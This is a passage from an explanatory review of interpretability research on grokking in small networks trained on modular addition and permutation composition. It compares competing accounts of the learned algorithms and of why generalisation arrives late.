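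To compare the designs, they used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. It was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side networks. (A figure caption gives slightly different values.) The 0.034 difference was still statistically significant, so the transformers are very similar in this respect but not the same. They also counted the holes in the shapes, over 100 seeds per model, and found mostly discs in the first layer of both kinds of transformer.

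### From the disc to the answer

These results are strong evidence that attention doesn't do all of the Clock's multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further, concluding that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. But the disc is only the input to the hidden layer. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which extends modular addition to a "multilingual" version, describes the Clock as computed jointly by attention and the hidden layer. Such a network could form a disc at the hidden layer's input and still compute the point for a + b.

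Zhong and colleagues also define the Pizza by its pattern of outputs rather than by the circuit that produces it. They justify this with a lemma that any symmetric combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y equals cos((x − y)/2) times some function of x + y. A network that starts by adding the two points therefore multiplies its result by this cosine factor, which depends on a − b. If the network has only one circle and its hidden layer has no constant terms, the factor must carry through to the logits, because doubling the input to a ReLU layer without constants doubles its output. To remove the factor, the network needs something besides the disc.

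It could get this from other circles, as Pizza networks do. Networks with ordinary attention also have another source, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe in an appendix. In addition to the simple wave, some first-layer units receive a second wave that depends directly on a + b, the kind of term that the Clock obtains by multiplication. The researchers consider attention too weak a non-linearity here to supply this term to every unit. On this reading, a network with ordinary attention is much like a Pizza network with a variable amount of Clock-like multiplication added.

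The older measures support the same conclusion. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. In their table, the team labels 0.775 a very strong difference, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two are very close under all metrics. However, it was still the smallest distance between any two designs on that measure.

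They also hypothesize, more broadly, that all four designs, including the one with the torus, approximate a single map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate steps. But the formula for that map is the pair of trigonometric identities the Clock uses. By this standard, an ideal Clock would also be the same algorithm as the Pizza, and it is hard to think of an accurate network with circular embeddings that wouldn't be.

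### The same problem with rearrangements

Two other teams have disagreed in a similar way about a single kind of network, trained to compose rearrangements of five objects. Carrying out any two of the 120 possible rearrangements in sequence gives another rearrangement. The rearrangements form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. The numbers used in modular addition also form a group, but there the order of the two inputs makes no difference.

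Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings hold ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output layer gives each answer c the logit

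tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A representation with a different matrix for every element gives the highest logit only to c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One has a single dimension and records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. The other is the standard representation, which has four dimensions. When the team removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of the product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, although that part made up only about 11% of the variation in the relevant units. The team did not work out how the ReLU units perform the multiplication.

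Chughtai and colleagues used these networks to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. The strong form holds that the same features and circuits appear every time, while the weak form holds that only the underlying principles recur. Across seven groups and two architectures, every network fitted the proposed algorithm, but the choice of representations varied from seed to seed. The researchers took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

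Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found that hidden units respond to cosets. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the one-dimensional case, where it is ordinary multiplication. In this group, one coset contains all the rearrangements that move an object from place 1 to place 5. Suppose the rearrangement that acts first moves an object from place 1 to place j, and the other moves an object from place i to place 5. Their product belongs to the coset exactly when i = j. A unit can check this if one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on i, and the other contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on j, because the total is zero exactly when i = j. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, the network can identify the whole rearrangement.

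The coset account also explains why the logits look like traces. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the number of points on which ab and c agree, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets would produce the same pattern of logits without multiplying representation matrices.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering 128 trained networks. For example, the account implies that only whether a total is zero matters, so an absolute value should work better than a ReLU, which also turns negative totals into zero. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell.

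*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found that both teams had identified real properties of the same units. The standard representation's matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which every matrix rearranges among themselves. A typical unit's input depends on where the matrix sends one of these vectors. That vector has only five possible destinations, so the input is constant on cosets, but its values come from the matrix.

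This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation far more often than another four-dimensional one, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 units, while the other needs 100.

They also applied a stricter test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had used earlier in 2024 on networks that pick the largest of four numbers. A good explanation should let a program guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. They trained 100 networks and turned each explanation into such a program. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time of an exhaustive check. The program based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network. A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, since the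 program may make overly cautious assumptions. But the team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew didn't fit the coset account, and the results still favored that account, so the interventions had been weak evidence for it.

The dispute isn't fully settled. About half of the networks fell outside Wu and colleagues' guarantee, and many of these visibly departed from the team's description, even though every network had both the representation property and the coset property. The latest theory supports part of the representation account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, each hidden unit settles on a single irreducible representation with probability one. The proof is for a network that squares its hidden inputs and trains on the complete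 table. It covers which representation each unit uses and how its weights line up, but doesn't establish that the network multiplies matrices or that cosets are unnecessary.

### Where to draw the line

The formal definition of an algorithmic phase transition requires a distance between circuits and a threshold, and researchers have to choose both. For networks that add correctly, the choices in this literature give quite different groupings:

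| Basis of comparison | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Final answers | One |
| Combining a few waves, as in the approximate remainder theorem | One, for the wave-based networks |
| Shape of the first-layer inputs | Disc and torus, with most transformers of both kinds in the disc group |
| Outputs and gradients | Pizza and Clock, with overlap and possible hybrids |
| Exact frequencies | Many, since the choice varies with the seed |

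There are still phases, but the shape of the first layer moves the boundary between them, which now separates networks that receive the embeddings side by side from the transformers. The more detailed groupings in the lower rows aren't automatically better. A grouping is useful if it predicts something about a network that can't be inferred from its accuracy. The Pizza label is useful because it predicts which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong. The approximate remainder theorem predicts how the number of frequencies grows with n, and the difference between Clock and Pizza hardly matters for that prediction.

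Some apparent differences come only from the researchers' choice of coordinates. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found networks that seemed to use all frequencies instead of a few, as if they had learned a different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this to the order in which the numbers were listed. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. Listing the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the apparent difference disappears. Reordering can't remove the difference between an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza, because both already place the numbers on the same circles. Nguyen still lists them as separate solutions.

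## What changes inside a network as it stops memorising?

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is about fully trained networks. During training, the clearest change is a jump in accuracy on unseen sums, which occurs at around epoch 10,000 in the run with p = 113. Nanda and colleagues showed that the wave-based computation grows gradually over the long period before this jump, which comes only as the network loses its remaining memorised answers. Later studies mostly support this order of events but divide it into stages differently.

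### Checking what the finished network computes

Nanda and colleagues had to identify the network's final computation before they could trace how it developed. In the trained network, the weights from the 512 hidden units to the 113 logits are almost entirely a combination of ten patterns: a cosine and a sine over the possible answers for each of the five key frequencies. Rebuilding the weights from these patterns leaves an error of less than 0.55% of their total size. Each pattern corresponds to a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the network computes with waves in a + b, this sum should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), where w is the pattern's frequency. A single wave of this form explains 93–98% of the variation in each of the ten sums.

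The team then replaced parts of the network with the fitted formulas, or deleted whatever the formulas left out, and measured the loss again. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
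| Keep only the ten wave directions in the hidden activations | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) | 0.00000005 |
| Delete the ten wave directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

In two of these tests, substituting the formulas reduced the loss to a half or a fifth of its normal value, whereas a rough approximation would have made the network worse. This suggests that the parts outside the waves were mostly noise by the end of training. Without the waves, the network did worse than random guessing.

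These tests mainly cover the path from the hidden layer to the logits, so they don't show that attention adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues found that only two of the four attention heads multiply waves, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads mostly enlarge the embeddings. On this account, the hidden layer has to do the multiplication for the remaining three frequencies, which fits the later evidence that attention carries out only part of the Clock computation.

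### Restricted and excluded loss

At any point in training, a Fourier transform can rewrite the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues used this to separate the waves the fully trained network uses from everything else, and measured how well each part performs alone.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. When it falls, the wave circuit alone is producing better predictions.

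Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. If it is low, the network can still answer those sums without the frequencies, so it must have memorised the answers. When excluded loss rises, the network can no longer answer the sums from memory and has come to depend on the key frequencies.

The second measure works because a memorised answer affects a single cell of the table of sums. A spike in one cell spreads over all the frequencies when written as a sum of waves, so deleting five of the 56 frequencies removes little of the spike but all of the wave circuit. In four other finished networks of the same design, this deletion raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11.

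Both definitions need the key frequencies, which researchers learn only from the finished network. For excluded loss, the team partly avoided this problem by also deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss, which doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. The curves were broadly similar.

### Three stages in one run

The two measures, together with the ordinary losses, divide the run into three stages:

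| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network does not use the frequencies it later relies on. During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely change, but the network is already producing the same right answers in a different way, and its squared weights fall steadily. During cleanup, the squared weights fall much faster, and the embedding and output weights concentrate sharply on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which favours the wave circuit because that circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised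 answers do.

A network with a working circuit can still fail on unseen sums for a long time, because its logits combine the wave part with the memorised part. Suppose that on an unseen sum the waves put the right answer 3 points ahead of every other, while the leftovers of memorisation shift each logit up or down at random by as much as 10 points. With 112 wrong answers, one of them will usually have the highest logit. If the leftovers shrink until they shift each logit by at most 1 point, the right answer will always have the highest logit, even though the waves are no stronger than before. On the training sums, the memorised part favours the right answer, so accuracy there stays at 100%.

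Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting everything except the key frequencies at successive points in training. The stripped-down network became accurate before the full network did. So the ability to generalise was present before the jump in test accuracy, and the rest of the network was masking it.

This finding counts against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that training wanders at random among weights that fit the training sums until it chances on a general solution. Such a search would show no steady progress beforehand. But the evidence for gradual change is strongest for the circuit's formation, and the cleanup is fairly abrupt even in the internal measures. The team also speculates that circuits form faster as they near completion, because improving one part helps more when the other parts already work.

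The four other seeds went through the same stages. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later boundaries varied from run to run. Without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network didn't form the circuit at all, rather than forming it and failing to clean up.

The delay again appeared only in a limited range of training-set sizes, 30–50% of the table at p = 113. Networks trained on 60% or more generalised straight away, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The modulus matters too, since a larger table provides more examples at the same percentage. At p = 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, and the network learned the rule immediately at every weight decay tested. At p = 53, 30% is only about 840 sums, and the network never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5.

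### A different division into stages

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also found three stages, but theirs were one of memorisation and two of generalisation. Their main run used p = 23, with 75% of the 529 sums for training and a weight decay of 2. The network had 512 hidden units and no attention. It added the embeddings of the two numbers at the start, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were the same input.

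This symmetry explains why the network had a test accuracy of about 70% by the end of the memorisation stage, around step 2,200, even though it hadn't learned the rule. Memorising a sum also gives the network the answer to its mirror image, and with 75% of the table in training, roughly 72% of the test sums should have their mirror image in the training set. A cell-by-cell map confirms that the network got all of those test sums right and all the others wrong.

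The other feature is the order in which the network memorised its examples. If both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are in the training set, what is really one input counts twice towards the loss. He and colleagues call such pairs common, and they call a training sum rare if its mirror image is missing from the training set. By about step 1,000, the network had mastered the common pairs but got all the rare sums wrong, including some it had earlier got right by chance. It learned the rare sums only after that. Test accuracy followed accuracy on the rare sums, falling from 5% to zero before it climbed. This is to be expected, because any training sum that mirrors a test sum is rare by definition.

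To follow what happened inside, the team measured how strongly each hidden unit concentrates on one frequency. For a list of wave strengths ν₁, ν₂ and so on, their measure is

(ν₁⁴ + ν₂⁴ + ...) / (ν₁² + ν₂² + ...)²,

which is 1 if a single entry contains all the strength and 1/n if n entries share it equally. They also tracked the size of the weights and whether each unit's output wave had twice the wave offset of its input wave, the pattern that Yip and colleagues had found in finished networks.

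By the end of memorisation, the offsets were already roughly aligned and one frequency had begun to dominate each unit, with the others still present as noise. In the second stage, the dominant frequency kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and test loss dropped sharply. The weights as a whole kept growing because larger logits still reduced the training loss. From about step 10,000, the training loss was too small to keep the weights growing, so weight decay shrank them, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

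In both accounts, memorisation comes first and weight decay later removes what doesn't belong to the wave solution. The accounts differ on when the waves appear. Nanda and colleagues found that the network didn't use the key frequencies during memorisation, whereas He and colleagues describe the memorising solution as a distorted version of the wave solution. The total size of the weights falls from epoch 1,400 in Nanda's run but grows until about step 10,000 in He's. The main improvement on unseen sums comes in the last stage of Nanda's run but in the middle stage of He's.

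The middle stage in the p = 23 run looks more like the start of cleanup than like circuit formation, and the last stage looks like a slow continuation of that cleanup. He and colleagues call both stages "cleanup". Much of what the other team calls circuit formation seems to happen during memorisation in this run.

The set-ups differ enough to explain much of this disagreement. At p = 113, a network trained on 75% of the table would have generalised without a delay. The weight decay of 2 is also weaker than it looks, because He and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001, so the weights shrink by 0.02% per step, compared with 0.1% in the p = 113 run. Weaker shrinkage would let the weights grow for longer. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of measures, because He and colleagues didn't track restricted or excluded loss. Measuring both in their run would take little compute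 and would show whether a usable circuit exists by step 2,200.

### The timing of compression

Networks that generalise also become simpler in a measurable sense, and several researchers have proposed that a pressure towards simplicity causes the switch. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested one version of this idea using effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a table of weights uses. Any such table is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the directions' shares of the total strength, then

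effective rank = exp(−s₁ ln s₁ − s₂ ln s₂ − ...).

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because the second contributes little.

They trained a transformer, much like the one in the p = 113 run, on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the sums for training and a weight decay of 1. Of 30 seeds, 29 generalised within 25,000 steps. The researchers define the onset of generalisation as the first time test accuracy reaches 95%. All 29 runs fitted their training sums within 250 steps, but onset ranged from step 6,500 to 21,000. This range helps test whether compression is a delayed effect of memorisation, because if it were, it should come at about the same step in every run.

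The effective rank of the weights leading into the hidden layer fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late (correlation 0.99). This result excludes the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay removes about 98% of the random starting weights and lowers the effective rank of every network. After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15–23% in seven that only memorised.

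The claim that compression follows generalisation is slightly too strong, though, because it depends on the 95% threshold. Effective rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34%. In 28 of the 29 runs, the fall began only after test accuracy had passed 10%. Compression in these transformers therefore happens during the transition and continues after it, but there is no sign that it comes first.

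Mehendale and Chopra also computed restricted and excluded loss in all 29 runs, a much larger test of the three-stage account than the original five runs. Restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it. The circuit's lead is probably longer than this, because they measured both midpoints within a window that opens 3,000 steps before the onset. At the start of that window, restricted loss already averaged 2.09, less than half the 4.57 of random guessing, while the full network got only 16% of the unseen sums right.

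Nanda and colleagues treat the rise in excluded loss as a sign that the circuit is forming, while Mehendale and Chopra treat it as a sign that the memorised part is disappearing. The second reading is more direct, since excluded loss measures how well the network performs with the waves removed. If it is right, the memorised part weakens while the circuit is still forming, so circuit formation and cleanup overlap more than the boundary at epoch 9,400 suggests.

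The researchers also counted how many directions in each table of weights the network needs to keep its logits within 10% of their normal values. In the four tables they followed most closely, the count fell from 27–53 directions 3,000 steps before the onset to 11–17 at the onset. In three of them, half of this decrease had happened 740–960 steps before the onset. So the outputs stopped depending on most directions well before effective rank fell fastest, and the unused directions seem to remain in the weights for a while.

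How long compression takes depends on which part of the network is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the embedding's effective rank falls about 20,000 steps after grokking. It also cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of the wave circuit reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Both findings are consistent with the waves forming first, then accuracy improving, and then most of the compression happening.

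### Forcing a network to be simple

We can't tell from timing alone what causes what, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced a network to have low rank from the start. If low rank causes generalisation, this network should generalise sooner. To limit the rank, they wrote a table of weights W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. W then has at most r independent directions, however training changes A and B.

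Splitting a table into two factors also changes how training proceeds, even when r is too large to limit the table's rank. In a simpler network without attention, the split alone brought the onset of generalisation forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 then delayed it to about step 4,100. The effect of low rank should therefore be measured against a network that has the same two factors but no limit. Comparing the limited network with the original would wrongly attribute a threefold speed-up to low rank, when it came from the split.

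The transformer results below come from five seeds per setting, and the average onsets include only the runs that generalised. The transformer's finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the weights leading into the hidden layer and about 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits are high enough to allow it.

| Limit on rank | Hidden-layer input: runs that generalised | Average onset | Embedding: runs that generalised | Average onset |
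|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, no limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 | 4 of 5 | 16,300 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,400 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

Nothing in the table suggests that limiting rank brings generalisation forward, though five seeds is a small sample. A rank limit of 32 on the hidden layer's input made almost no difference, and tighter limits made generalisation less reliable. Rank limits on the embedding prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs, and strangely, a limit of 32 did more harm than a limit of 24. A few settings had early average generalisation times, but some or most of their runs failed, so those averages aren't evidence of a speed-up.

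Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of the change and not its cause. The limits alone don't quite establish this, because they were in force from the first step, when a network may need spare directions to find the solution. Compression could still play some part if it came later. The simpler network supports their conclusion more directly. In all 15 of its main runs, effective rank started to fall only after the onset, on average about 6,400 steps later, when test accuracy was already at or near 100%. With ten times the weight decay, that network still generalised in all five runs, and its effective rank afterwards fell by only about 0.5%.

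## Why does training replace one working solution with another?

If compression mostly follows generalisation, it can't cause a network to switch from memorised sums to the rule. The best-tested alternative builds on Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that weight decay favours the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. Researchers have confirmed predictions based on this explanation, but some networks generalise late even without weight decay. In those networks, the training loss itself must drive the change.

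A network that gets every training sum right can still lower this loss by scaling up its logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 above each of the 112 wrong ones. The loss is then ln(1 + 112e⁻⁵), or about 0.56. Doubling all the logits widens the gap to 10 and lowers the loss to about 0.005 without changing any answer. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes.

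### Smaller weights for the same logits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They propose that grokking occurs when a memorising and a generalising circuit can both fit the training data, and the generalising one is more efficient but forms more slowly. The network therefore memorises first. Later, it can produce the same logits with a smaller weight norm by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

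They illustrate this with a model containing two fixed lookup tables that give the same logits on the training examples. Each table has an adjustable strength w, and P is the weight norm it needs at strength 1. The cost of weight decay is proportional to

(w_gen^(1/κ) P_gen)² + (w_mem^(1/κ) P_mem)².

κ describes how quickly outputs grow with the weights. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. The training loss depends only on w_gen + w_mem, so the best solution divides that total in the way that gives the smallest weight penalty. For κ below 2, each strength is then proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In the main simulation κ was 1.2, P_gen was 1 and P_mem was 2, so the exponent is −3 and the generalising table should end up eight times as strong. For κ of 2 or more, the more efficient table should supply the whole total.

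The simulation produced grokking under these conditions. When the two tables could grow equally fast, the delay disappeared, and when the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. But Varma and colleagues set the generalising table's slow start by hand, and they do not explain why generalising circuits form slowly in real networks.

### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store another answer for nearly every example added to the training set, so P_mem grows with the number of examples, D. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new examples right, so P_gen stays the same. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which the two are equal:

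P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

The network should keep memorising when the training set is below this size, because memorising then incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than generalising. With a larger training set, it should eventually generalise. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it may speed up the switch but shouldn't change the training-set size above which it happens.

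Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with p = 113 to measure separately the weight norm needed for memorising and for generalising. Some networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise. The more examples these networks had, the larger the weight norm they needed to reach a given logit. Others trained on so much of the table that the wave patterns made up more than 95% of the size of their logits, and their weight norm didn't depend on the number of examples. However, efficiency varied a lot between seeds, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some generalising ones.

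Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a set well below the critical size. They call this ungrokking. To test the prediction, they trained networks on the whole table and then on small parts of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy dropped from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. Ungrokking is hard to explain unless memorising has some advantage on small datasets, because the smaller training set contains only sums that the network already gets right.

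Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and generalise only partly. The researchers call this outcome semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, and others reached it only temporarily. One network with 1,532 training sums reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient generalising circuit. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory also allows one circuit to take over completely.

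The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts from. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training sums. Networks that had first learned the whole table were still at about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

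The most serious problem with the theory in this form is that it can't explain grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits on its own, but more slowly, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. In what they call lazy training, the weights w move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network's output f is almost linear in the change:

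f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features, and training only finds the best combination of them. A network can often fit its training data this way, but it generalises badly if the random starting features don't suit the task. In rich training, the features change. According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking occurs when a network fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later, as it reduces the remaining error.

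Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the function ½(β · x)², which depends on the input x only through its component along one direction, β. With d input dimensions, a network with fixed features needs about d² examples to learn this function, while one that can turn its features towards β needs only about d. Between these amounts, a lazy network, whose features stay nearly fixed, can fit the training data without generalising. In the experiments, a network that started out lazy first fitted a linear function of the input, which raised the test loss. Its weights then aligned with β, and the test loss fell. The researchers used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the weight norm increased during training.

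Kumar and colleagues found the same increase in weight norm in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, again without weight decay. So a network can generalise late without shrinking its weights. This doesn't show that memorising was more efficient, because they didn't look for the smallest weights that could memorise the same examples. Their account also explains the link that *Omnigrok* had found between grokking and large starting weights, since larger starting weights make training lazier. But the causal role of the weight norm was still unclear, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

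A more direct test is to multiply the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier, because a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a small enough constant removed the delay. Stronger weight decay also removed the delay, and increasing the constant then brought it back.

However, the same transformer is the hardest case for this theory. Kumar and colleagues report in an appendix that it still grokked even though its loss departed from the lazy approximation early in training. They conclude that a change from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

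The two theories are partly compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly approaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts to the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift, and without it the change tends to be later and less sharp.

### When rounding stops training

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which matters for networks trained without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many failures to generalise to the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by replacing each logit z with e^z and dividing by the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1, so a wrong answer disappears from the total if its logit is more than about 16 below the right answer's. If all the wrong answers disappear, the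 computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer's logit no longer contributes to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

Networks collapsed sooner on smaller training sets because these are easier to fit. With 40% of the table for p = 113, a network with two hidden layers collapsed before making any progress on unseen sums. With more data, it began to generalise before collapse stopped it. This may explain why early results on weight decay conflicted. The best-known network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay after training on half its table, whereas the one Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% did not.

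Prieto and colleagues then used 64-bit numbers in the softmax, which delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. They also replaced e^z with a function that grows much more slowly, z + 1 for positive z and 1/(1 − z) for negative z. With this change alone, the network that had been stuck at chance generalised when trained on 40% of the table without weight decay, while its weight norm increased substantially. When they removed the right answers' contribution to the gradient in a network that was generalising, its progress stopped.

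They also identified why the logits become so large. After a network fits its training data, much of each update simply enlarges the existing weights, which raises all the logits without changing any answers. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9. The team designed a training rule that removes this part of the gradient:

∇L − ((w · ∇L)/(w · w)) w.

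With this rule and no weight decay, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without a separate memorisation stage. This is strong evidence that much of the usual delay comes from enlarging the logits. On this view, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the same direction.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) provide further support in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. They forced the internal vectors of a one-layer transformer to have length 1. Without weight decay, none of the networks generalised within 50,000 epochs if the output weights could still grow. When the researchers also fixed the length of each answer's output weights, so that no logit could exceed 10, all ten networks generalised, after 1,240 epochs on average. An ordinary network with weight decay generalised in only two of ten runs. The researchers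 caution that their constraints change both the geometry of the vectors and the scale of the output, so they can't say which caused the speed-up.

Prieto and colleagues' work on rounding errors also shows limits to the lazy-to-rich explanation. They found that rescaling the output could lengthen or shorten the delay before generalisation in networks that generalised anyway. In deeper networks, or with the usual cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, no scale they tried produced generalisation. Kumar and colleagues' examples without weight decay used squared error, which penalises overly large outputs and so keeps the logits from growing without limit.

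The rounding account doesn't explain why the rest of the gradient leads to the rule. Prieto and colleagues cite a theorem by Lyu and Li that may explain it. In networks whose outputs scale with their weights in a regular way, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answers' lead over the wrong ones, relative to the weight norm, even after the network gets every answer right. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. An efficient circuit could therefore replace a less efficient one without weight decay, if rounding doesn't end training first.

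### Regions of low loss

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) define a dataset's low-loss region as all settings of the weights whose loss on that dataset is below a chosen threshold. If the regions for the training and test sums overlap only partly, a network can first reach weights that give low loss only on the training sums, and later reach weights that give low loss on both. The researchers argue that this mismatch, which depends on the architecture and the data, is the root cause of grokking, and that learning rate and weight decay only affect the path the weights take.

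The main experiment used addition modulo 97 and a two-layer transformer without weight decay. The network grokked when it trained on a random half of the addition table. The next splits kept a + b and b + a together, either both in the training set or both in the test set, without changing the size of the training set. Test accuracy then stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits.

The paired split has less variety, because knowing a + b already gives the answer to b + a. To measure this, Tian and colleagues counted the sums that appear in training in at least one of their two orders:

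| Training set | Share of sums covered in at least one order | Complete grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% of the table | 75% | Yes |
| Random 45% | 70% | Yes |
| Random 40% | 64% | No |
| Half the table, 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 68% | Yes |
| Half the table, 70% kept together | 65% | No |
| Half the table, all kept together | 50% | No |

In both kinds of split, grokking appeared somewhere between 64% and 70% coverage, so the number of distinct facts predicts the outcome better than the number of training examples. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that a critical dataset size is an incomplete explanation. But the rest of the efficiency theory could still hold if dataset size is measured in distinct facts.

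The paired split may also prevent grokking only when there is no weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra's random training sets covered about 51% of the sums by the same measure, also at p = 97, and nearly all of their networks generalised with weight decay. Their transformer had one layer instead of two, and some of their test sums had a mirror image in training, so the comparison isn't exact. Repeating the paired-split experiment with weight decay, or with the modified softmax, would show whether the data or the training method is the obstacle.

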